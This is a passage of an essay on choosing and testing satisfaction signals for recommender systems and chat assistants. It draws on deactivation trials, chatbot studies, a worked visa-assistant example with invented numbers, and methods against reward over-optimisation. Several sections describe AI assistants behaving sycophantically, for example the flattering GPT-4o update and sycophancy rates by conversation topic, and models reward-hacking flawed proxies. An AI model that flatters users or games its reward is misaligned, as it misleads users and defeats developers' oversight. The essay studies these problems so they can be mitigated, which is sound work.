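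Some answers have a large effect. Mara lost her visa because of the missing form, and her life satisfaction might drop by two points. But her monthly score wouldn't show which of 300 answers caused the drop. She could tell the company if it asked, but then it would be collecting a hindsight rating of that answer, not a judgement of her life.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

Randomised trials avoid the problem of assigning credit because they test a whole product at once. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Before randomising 2,897 users, they asked each one for the smallest payment they would accept to stay off Facebook for those four weeks, under rules that gave users a reason to answer truthfully. The main comparison covered roughly 1,700 people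 who had asked for less than $102.

Those who left Facebook spent more time offline, watching television alone and socialising with friends and family, and knew less about the news. An index of their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. Life satisfaction, one part of the index, measured with questions from Diener's scale, rose by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. By the formula above, a simple trial would need about 1,900 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a change of 0.09, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain.

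Before the 2020 presidential election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users for a much larger study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025). All of them spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks and paid the rest $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks. Having everyone deactivate made the two groups less likely to answer differently just because they knew what the study was about.

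This time participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, rather than how satisfied they were with their lives. This measures felt satisfaction from memory.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in the index of emotional state | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| p-value on its own | below 0.001 | 0.016 |
| Value after correction for testing many outcomes | 0.002 | 0.139 |
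| Position of a typical user afterwards (50th percentile before) | 52.4th percentile | 51.6th percentile |

The evidence for a small benefit from leaving Facebook is strong, but the Instagram result didn't pass the test the researchers had set in advance. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 standard deviations. This finding is plausible and worth testing in another trial, because the researchers chose to examine that group only after making their plan.

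Tracking data from some participants' phones showed that they spent about three-quarters of the time they would have spent on Facebook, and all of the time they would have spent on Instagram, on other apps. The study therefore largely compares Facebook or Instagram with other apps. It also included only people willing to leave for $25 a week, and fewer than 1% of those invited completed it. People who would have asked for much more, perhaps because Facebook was their main way to keep in touch with their families, might have felt worse without it.

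Allcott and colleagues also estimated the effects from their data using the usual methods for studies without random assignment. These estimates differed from the experimental ones, and the direction of the difference was not predictable. This is another reason to distrust a reward model trained on logs to predict which users are satisfied with their lives.

### Payment, mood and life satisfaction

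The four-week Facebook experiment from 2018 is especially useful for comparing senses of satisfaction because it measured three in the same group of people. The researchers also texted participants during the four weeks to ask how they felt at the time.

| Measure | Closest sense | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest payment to leave Facebook for four weeks | Desire in the behavioural sense | Median about $100, mean about $180 |
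| Replies to text messages about current feelings | Felt satisfaction | Slightly better without Facebook, but not distinguishable from no change |
| Agreement with statements about one's life | Life-satisfaction judgement | Better without Facebook by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation |

A company that looked only at the payments would conclude that Facebook was worth a great deal to its users. The life-satisfaction answers suggest that they were slightly better off without it, and the text messages don't clearly support either conclusion. These are averages, but one person could easily give all three answers. Suppose a woman asks for $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks because her running club arranges its meetings there. Without it she feels much the same from hour to hour, but she sees more of her friends, and at the end of the four weeks she thinks her life is going slightly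 better.

Part of the difference may arise because some participants overestimated how much they would miss Facebook. After four weeks away, participants asked for up to 14% less money to leave again, and they went on using Facebook less than before. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the payments people ask for may overstate what Facebook is worth to them. But participants still asked for most of the original amount, so they weren't simply wrong to want Facebook.

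The payment a person asks for also depends on what everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that US students wanted about $59 on average to leave TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed, but would have paid about $28 on average for everyone at their university, including themselves, to leave. A student may want TikTok mainly because she doesn't want to be the only one without it. Her $59 would then be a poor estimate of how much TikTok improves her life, even though it accurately describes her choice.

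### Long trials of chat assistants

Researchers have run fewer long trials of chat assistants, and they have mostly measured loneliness and social life. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, March 2025), by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reports a four-week trial in which 981 people were to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The four main outcomes were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it, and did not include life satisfaction.

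Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes. People who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone who is becoming lonelier may talk to a chatbot more.

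The trial did randomise the type of chatbot. Among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, those who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. This comparison is hard to interpret because the expressive voice made people talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, so holding time constant removes part of the voice's effect.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) is more informative about sycophancy because it includes both ratings of each conversation and a later outcome. The three-week trial assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant discussed personal problems with it every other day. Users of the sycophantic assistant felt better after their conversations and found them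 more helpful than users of the neutral one. Yet over the three weeks they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70; d = 0.20). They spent about as much time with other people as before, but felt almost as well understood by the assistant as by the people they knew.

A company that trained on ratings of each conversation would have chosen the sycophantic assistant. But social satisfaction covers only part of a person's life, and the difference is modest. Ibrahim and colleagues also preregistered this outcome as exploratory, so the result needs replication.

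Some chatbot studies ask about life satisfaction, but they don't isolate the chatbot's effect. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) tested AI assistance with writing about gratitude and used Diener's full scale. The average rose from 22.3 before the exercise to 23.8 after it, but those figures combine all versions of the exercise, so the rise could reflect the writing itself or a wish to please the researchers. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later, and included life satisfaction in a broader well-being score. They didn't assign anyone to use or avoid the app, so people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to it more.

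Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest equivalent to the Facebook trials. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, they asked 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. The researchers offered $80 for the two weeks and $5.71 for the single day. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

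Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group (p = 0.028), and that group met more people in person. Some said they had asked family or colleagues for help they would normally have gotten from AI, such as recipes. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 among the 442 people who answered again. In the 14-day group, 86% completed the trial's final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group. Adjusting for this uneven dropout gave similar results, although no adjustment can rule out differences that the researchers didn't measure.

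Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI had no significant effect on emotional state or psychological well-being. Their well-being questionnaires covered more than life satisfaction, and their main results don't report life satisfaction separately. The lack of a significant effect is also weak evidence that giving up AI makes no difference. At the two-week follow-up, the estimated improvement in well-being was 0.065 standard deviations (p = 0.32), which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.19. That range includes both no effect and an improvement about three times as large as the one in emotional state from leaving Facebook.

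## Testing and choosing a satisfaction signal

Trials of a whole product take weeks and can still produce estimates too uncertain to support a conclusion. A company that releases new versions every few days will therefore keep using faster signals, such as thumbs ratings and short surveys. It can at least test whether the version that scores higher on the fast signal also scores higher on what the company means by satisfaction.

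### A test in six steps

1. Name the sense of satisfaction, the person it applies to and the time. For a visa assistant, the target could be desire fulfilment: the applicant has her visa within three months of asking.
2. Write down the assumption that links the signal to the target, in a form that could prove false. For thumbs ratings, it might be that people can tell from reading a list whether it is complete.
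3. Measure the target directly in a random sample of users, including people who never press a button.
4. Assign users at random to two versions of the system, and compare the versions on both the signal and the target.
5. Train a version on the signal, then repeat the comparison with that version.
6. Before any results arrive, decide what would stop a launch and who has the power to stop it.

Writing the assumption down is sometimes enough to show that it is false. For example, an applicant who has to ask which documents they need can't tell whether the list they get is complete. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) likewise says that, for A/B tests in general, experimenters need a principled reason to think that a change in the proxy goes with a change in the long-term outcome.

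Even if users who give good ratings also tend to get good results, a company that relies on those ratings can still choose the wrong version, so this correlation can't replace the fourth step.

### Two visa assistants

Suppose 2,000 people in Mara's position ask for a list of documents. The company randomly gives half of them assistant A, which writes short, confident lists, and the other half assistant B, which writes complete lists full of conditions. It asks everyone how they felt about the answer, and three months later it finds out who has a visa. (All the numbers are invented.)

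| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Felt satisfied, got a visa | 500 | 700 |
| Felt satisfied, no visa | 400 | 50 |
| Did not feel satisfied, got a visa | 20 | 150 |
| Did not feel satisfied, no visa | 80 | 100 |
| Felt satisfaction | 90% | 75% |
| Visas | 52% | 85% |

In practice the company would see only a few ratings. If 4% of satisfied users press thumbs-up and 8% of the others press thumbs-down, A gets 36 thumbs-up and 8 thumbs-down, which is 82% positive. B gets 30 and 20, or 60%. The difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even with so few ratings. The company would launch A, and 330 fewer of every thousand applicants would get a visa than with B.

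Yet felt satisfaction correlates positively with getting a visa under both assistants, at about 0.21 for A and 0.40 for B. The correlation across all 2,000 users is also positive, at about 0.20, so it wouldn't reveal the problem either. Among A's users, 56% of those who were satisfied got a visa, compared with 20% of those who weren't. For B, the figures are 93% and 60%, so even B's dissatisfied users got visas more often than A's satisfied ones. The correlation within each assistant compares users who received similar lists, but the company has to choose between A's lists and B's.

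Researchers in medical trials often measure a surrogate, such as a blood test, because the outcome that matters takes years to appear. Statisticians know that a treatment can improve the surrogate and still make the outcome worse, even when better surrogate results are associated with better outcomes. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) adds that this can happen even when the surrogate itself is known to improve the outcome.

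*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives conditions that together do rule it out. Treat A as a proposed replacement for B:

- Under each version, people with a better signal tend to have better outcomes. This holds, as the correlations show.
- The new version improves the signal. This holds too, because 90% is more than 75%.
- Among people with the same signal, those on the new version do at least as well as those on the old one. This fails. Satisfied users get a visa 56% of the time with A and 93% of the time with B.

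The company can check the first two conditions on its old system and in an ordinary A/B test, but it can't check the last without finding out which users of each assistant got visas. Detecting a difference this large would take only about 30 people per group, by the standard formula for comparing two percentages.

Life satisfaction would be a far less sensitive target. If getting a visa adds 0.1 point to a person's answer on the 0 to 10 scale, B raises the average by only 0.033 points. With a standard deviation of 2, the company would need about 57,600 people per group to have a good chance of detecting the increase.

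### Why the test has to be repeated

A and B are existing systems, but training on a signal produces a new one, which favours whatever answers the signal overrates. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) builds this into its definition of reward hacking. It counts a proxy as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward while the system behaves as usual. In a traffic simulation, average speed was a reasonable proxy for short commutes, but a policy optimised for the proxy did worse than typical human driving.

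An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a proxy can fail in this way. An assistant has three possible answers to a prompt: a good one (quality 0.9) and a middling one (0.6), each given 49% of the time, and a bad one (0.4), given 2% of the time. The reward weights quality at 60% and some irrelevant feature at 40%. Suppose only the bad answer has the feature, with a score of 1. The rewards are 0.54 for the good answer, 0.36 for the middling one and 0.64 for the bad one.

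Before training, reward and quality correlate at about 0.82 because the bad answer is rare. Light training moves probability from the middling answer to the good one, which raises average quality from 0.74 to about 0.82. Heavier training shifts probability to the bad answer, and average quality falls towards 0.4. A test after light training would show only the improvement, so a company needs to test at the strength of training it will use.

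This is a worst case, and most product changes are milder. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from large platforms, about using short experiments to predict long-run effects. Most participants thought effects seldom change direction over time. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months in 95% of cases.

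The exceptions include changes to content quality. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer penalties for low-quality content, such as clickbait. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active than everyone else after two years. When YouTube demoted videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months.

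The long-run outcomes in this literature are mainly business metrics, such as the number of daily users six months later. The Netflix figure is therefore good evidence that early engagement predicts later engagement, but not that either tracks satisfaction. The figure may also overstate how well short tests predict long-run outcomes, because platforms tend to stop experiments that start badly and so rarely learn how those would have ended. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence on the subject is scarce.

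They also warn against assuming that a signal validated for one kind of change will work for another. One participant described how a team might find that engagement after 7 days predicts engagement after 60, and then send everyone a notification every seventh day. The 7-day figure would rise but would no longer be a good predictor of 60-day engagement. Similarly, if thumbs ratings were higher for the better of two page layouts, that would be little evidence that they would also be higher for the better of two ways of writing visa advice.

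### Deciding in advance what stops a launch

When OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update, some of its evaluations could block a launch. According to OpenAI, these mostly covered direct harms by malicious users, and it used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress. The testers who thought the model felt slightly off therefore had no rule to support their objection when the numbers were favourable. OpenAI has since promised to "formally consider behavioral issues" as possible grounds for blocking a launch, according to techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong*.

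The company might release a new version of the visa assistant only if it can rule out a fall of more than five percentage points in the share of users who get visas, however good the version's thumbs ratings are. If B is the current version and the same share of users get visas with the new one, this takes about 630 people per group for 80% power at a one-sided 5% level. Ruling out a fall of more than two points takes about 3,900 per group. The company has to choose the margin before it sees the results, because afterwards people may be tempted to widen it so that the new version passes.

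The rule should also cover groups of users separately. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted on the programmer Willison's weblog, reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations seeking personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A 10% limit on the overall rate would not have flagged either topic.

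### Asking later and checking outcomes

If a signal fails the test, the most direct fix is to ask for a hindsight rating instead. Hinge's *What is We Met* describes how the dating app does this. A few days after two people exchange phone numbers, the app asks each whether they went on a date and whether the other is the type of person they would like to see again. It takes a "no" into account in later recommendations.

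This is close to desire fulfilment, and the user is the best judge of it. But the question reaches only people who exchanged numbers, and it comes too early to show whether a relationship lasted. A slow signal is also easy to neglect. Hinge cited a double-digit increase in matches when it described its 2025 update to the recommendation system. A match shows that two people were interested in each other's profiles, before either could know how a date would go.

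A company can check an outcome directly when someone else knows it. With Mara's permission, it could look up the status of her application. This would avoid relying on her memory or willingness to answer, but it takes time, raises privacy concerns and works only for outcomes that leave a record. It can also create a new proxy. An assistant trained on the share of applications that succeed could improve its score by discouraging people with weak cases from applying. The company should therefore count everyone who asked for help, including those who gave up.

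Training on simulated outcomes avoids the wait for real ones, but it relies on the simulator being accurate. For visa advice, a simpler check is to compare each document list with the consulate's published requirements on the day the assistant writes it. This would catch a missing form, but not a bad photograph or a consulate that ignores its own rules.

### Anchoring on a rare signal

Some signals are too rare to train on alone but have a fairly clear meaning. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) use one such signal to estimate what more common behaviour indicates about value to users. They studied Twitter's notifications, which users could dismiss with a button labelled "See less often". They call this button an anchor and assume that nobody who valued a notification would press the button.

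Suppose, as a simplification, that 10% of people who don't value a notification press the button and nobody else does. If 2% of the people who reply press it, then 20% of them didn't value the notification and 80% did. If 4% of the people who only open the notification press the button, then 60% of them valued it. The company can thus infer the values of opening and replying from data rather than setting them by hand.

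Real users complicate this because they usually open a notification before deciding they want fewer like it. People who never open one seldom press the button to see fewer, even if it doesn't interest them. Unless the model accounts for this, opening looks like a sign of dislike. The table shows the estimated probability that a user values a notification, given what she did. Each estimate starts from 0.5.

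| Behaviour | Without allowing for this | Allowing for this |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the notification | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watches the video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Replies | 0.570 | 0.932 |

Milli and colleagues found the problem because their first set of numbers looked wrong. Acting on that suspicion was sensible, but it let their expectations influence their findings. To estimate roughly how often people open notifications they value, they also assumed that notifications sent at random had no value to anyone.

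The choice of anchor matters more than any of this. Twitter's "favorite" button is a weaker anchor than it might seem, because people also used it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. A company has to interview users to find that out. Milli and colleagues list other evidence a company should collect, such as whether the inferred values predict survey answers and whether complaints rise once the system optimises for them. They tested only whether the values came out in a plausible order.

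Meta uses its Reels interest survey in a similar way. It weights the answers to correct for who responds, then gives videos with high predicted interest a "modest boost" in the ranking and pushes down those with low predicted interest.

Anchoring requires little beyond logs the company already has, but any error in the anchor can spread to every score. A click on "See less often" shows that a user was annoyed enough to act, so it would miss Mara's case, because she was pleased. A visa assistant would need a different anchor, such as messages from users who come back to say which document was missing.

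### Floors instead of weighted sums

A company that measures both thumbs and visas still has to combine them. Suppose it uses a weighted sum:

score = w × positive share of thumbs + (1 − w) × share who get visas

B wins by 0.73 to 0.67 with w at 0.5, but A wins by 0.73 to 0.68 with w at 0.7. The order changes at about 0.60, and nothing in the data shows whether w should be above or below that. At any weight above zero, an assistant can make up for some lost visas by being pleasant enough to users.

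Setting a floor stops high ratings from making up for too few visas. The company rejects any version with which fewer than, say, 80% of users get visas, and uses thumbs ratings only to choose among the rest. It therefore rejects A whatever its ratings. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the equivalent in training, which is to maximise one reward while keeping others above set minimums. A common method still uses a weight, but one that rises while the system is below the floor and falls once the system is comfortably above it. Han and colleagues suggested a constraint of this kind for Meta's heart reactions.

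*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) takes a similar approach when an assistant chooses its answer. It reports that a reward model for harmlessness gave scores from −36 to 0, and that about 90% of answers scoring above −12 were harmless. It argues that there is little reason to raise the score past that point, so the assistant can concentrate on its main objective.

The example also shows that answers above a floor can still be harmful, as about one in ten were. All versions above the floor count as equally acceptable, whether 81% or 99% of users get visas. And if the floor uses a helpfulness score from people who can't spot a missing form, both of Mara's lists will pass.

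### Limiting optimisation

A company can train less on a signal instead of changing it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys ways to do this, such as stopping early and capping how far a model may move from its starting point. It notes that reward hacking returns after training if the system generates many answers and shows the user the one with the highest score, so that step needs a limit too.

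To choose the limit, developers can train several models on the reward and plot their reward scores against a more trusted measure of quality. They find the reward level beyond which quality falls in each run, then train the real system only up to the lowest such level. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes this procedure with a larger reward model as the trusted measure. For visa advice, the trusted measure would have to include visa outcomes. Han and colleagues used a simpler method, comparing a few weights on the heart reward. At the lower weight they saw no repeated goodbyes, although farewells were already more common.

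In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train a system to do as well as possible under the worst of all the rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy. In their experiments, this gave better worst-case results than an earlier method, but the system gives up gains that depend on the proxy being right.

Limiting training on a signal makes sense only if some training on it is useful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two flawed proxies in a small mathematical model where the true reward starts at 0.31. One proxy overrates answers that are initially rare. Training on it raises the true reward to about 0.67 before it falls to 0.40, so stopping early helps. The other overrates an answer that is already common, and the true reward falls from the start. Thumbs ratings for visa advice could easily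 overrate a common answer too, since an assistant needs little training to write a short, confident list. Stopping early would then reduce the damage, but not training on thumbs at all would be better.

### The autonomy objection

Asking later, checking outcomes and setting floors all allow a company to act against what a user chose or approved at the time. A critic could object that this replaces the user's judgement with the designer's. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their method starts with a question about "what the designer values".

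Mara is an adult who read a list and liked it. She bears the consequences of a refusal, and she may have reasons that the company can't see. The fee might go up tomorrow, or she might be applying mostly to please her sister and not mind much if she fails. A company that overrules her based on statistics about other applicants treats her as an average applicant.

A company that decides what is good for its users also has a commercial interest in the answer. "Long-term value" can easily turn into retention, and a company that no longer has to take ratings at face value can push whatever it sells and call it good for people. Users then have no easy way to object, because the company can dismiss their complaints as short-term thinking. Its mistakes also affect far more people than a parent's misjudgment about one child's evening, because a ranking rule applies a single idea of a good evening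 to a billion people.

Later judgments are not obviously more authoritative than earlier ones, either. A woman who spent her twenties in a band may wish at forty that she had studied law, and at sixty be glad she didn't. Training on the regrets of forty-year-olds would favor her judgment at forty over her judgment at sixty.

Designers can't avoid such judgements. Somebody at X decided that a copied link should count as much as 40 likes, and somebody at every chat company decided to put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under the answer instead of asking for a rating by email a month later. But this doesn't mean that every design leaves users equally free.

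A better reply separates what people want from how they get it. Mara set the goal herself when she asked for help with a visa, so checking whether she got one measures the assistant against her own goal. The consulate, not the designer, decides the result. She gave the thumbs-up because of a false belief she got from the assistant, and respecting her choice doesn't require leaving her misinformed. The company can test whether that belief mattered by telling her about the missing form. If she changes her mind, her first rating reflected a mistake about how to get the visa. If she still wants the short list, the company should let her have it.

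This reply doesn't cover people who know all the facts and still do what they wish they didn't. Anwar and colleagues quote Saint Paul, who complained that he did what he hated, and they mention YouTube viewers who describe being "sucked down a rabbit hole" of videos they consider mediocre. A company that helps such people stop isn't imposing an outside standard on them, but someone has to decide which of their wishes is the real one. Anwar and colleagues deliberately leave the meaning of "enrichment" open. It can mean stated preferences, long-term benefits or something else, and whoever builds the system has to choose.

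The author who returned *Lawrence of Arabia* unwatched eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight. So the wish to watch it was sincere, and Netflix would have been wrong to infer otherwise from four months of neglect.

Companies can let users decide more of this by asking them in advance. For example, a user could set a nightly cutoff for the app or choose whether an assistant should be blunt or gentle. People who don't use these settings still get the default.

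OpenAI made two changes in August 2025 that raise the objection to different degrees. ChatGPT now suggests a break during long sessions, which is easy to defend because the user can dismiss the suggestion with one tap. OpenAI also says ChatGPT should help people think through questions such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" rather than answer them. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) gives a related aim, helping people "make up their own minds". Withholding an answer may well protect a nineteen-year-old who asks after one bad evening, but it also denies a frank opinion to a woman who has thought about the question for a year and decided she wants one.

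The objection is therefore strongest when a company withholds something that a well-informed user asks for. It is much weaker against measuring outcomes, giving people facts they lack, or asking them again later, because the user still chooses the goal in each case.

### When an immediate rating is the right target

When someone wants an experience for itself, such as laughing at a joke or enjoying a song, felt satisfaction and desire fulfilment coincide, and a rating right afterwards is good evidence of both. Someone who asks for a joke knows when it ends whether she laughed, and nothing she learns later will change that. A rating a month later would be worse evidence, because she would have forgotten the joke. Some songs take several hearings to enjoy, though, so a service that relied on first ratings would underrate them.

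Comfort is harder to classify. A man whose dog has just died may only want to feel a little better, in which case how he feels afterwards is the right measure. If he asks whether he should have taken the dog to the vet sooner, he may also want the truth. The company could train on his rating but require a minimum level of accuracy, so that the assistant can choose kind words but not invent facts.

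The table matches common purposes with a sense of satisfaction and a signal that suits it.

| Purpose | Sense | Suitable signal |
|---|---|---|
| Improve advice with a result that others can check, such as a visa application | Desire fulfilment | The result itself, for everyone who asked; between checks, a comparison with the official requirements |
| Improve advice with a result only the user can judge, such as how to settle a quarrel | Desire fulfilment | The user's own report, days or weeks later |
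| Choose jokes or songs | Felt satisfaction | A rating at the end of each item |
| Comfort someone | Felt satisfaction | How the person feels afterwards, with a floor for accuracy |
| Choose videos for an evening | Desire fulfilment, for wants about how to spend time | A survey the next day on whether the time was well spent, extended to other sessions by a model |
| Compare whole products or major redesigns | Life-satisfaction judgement | A life-satisfaction question in a large randomised trial lasting weeks |
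| Find faulty answers quickly | None directly | Thumbs-down and written complaints, for staff to read |
| Predict what people will open | None directly | Clicks and watch time |
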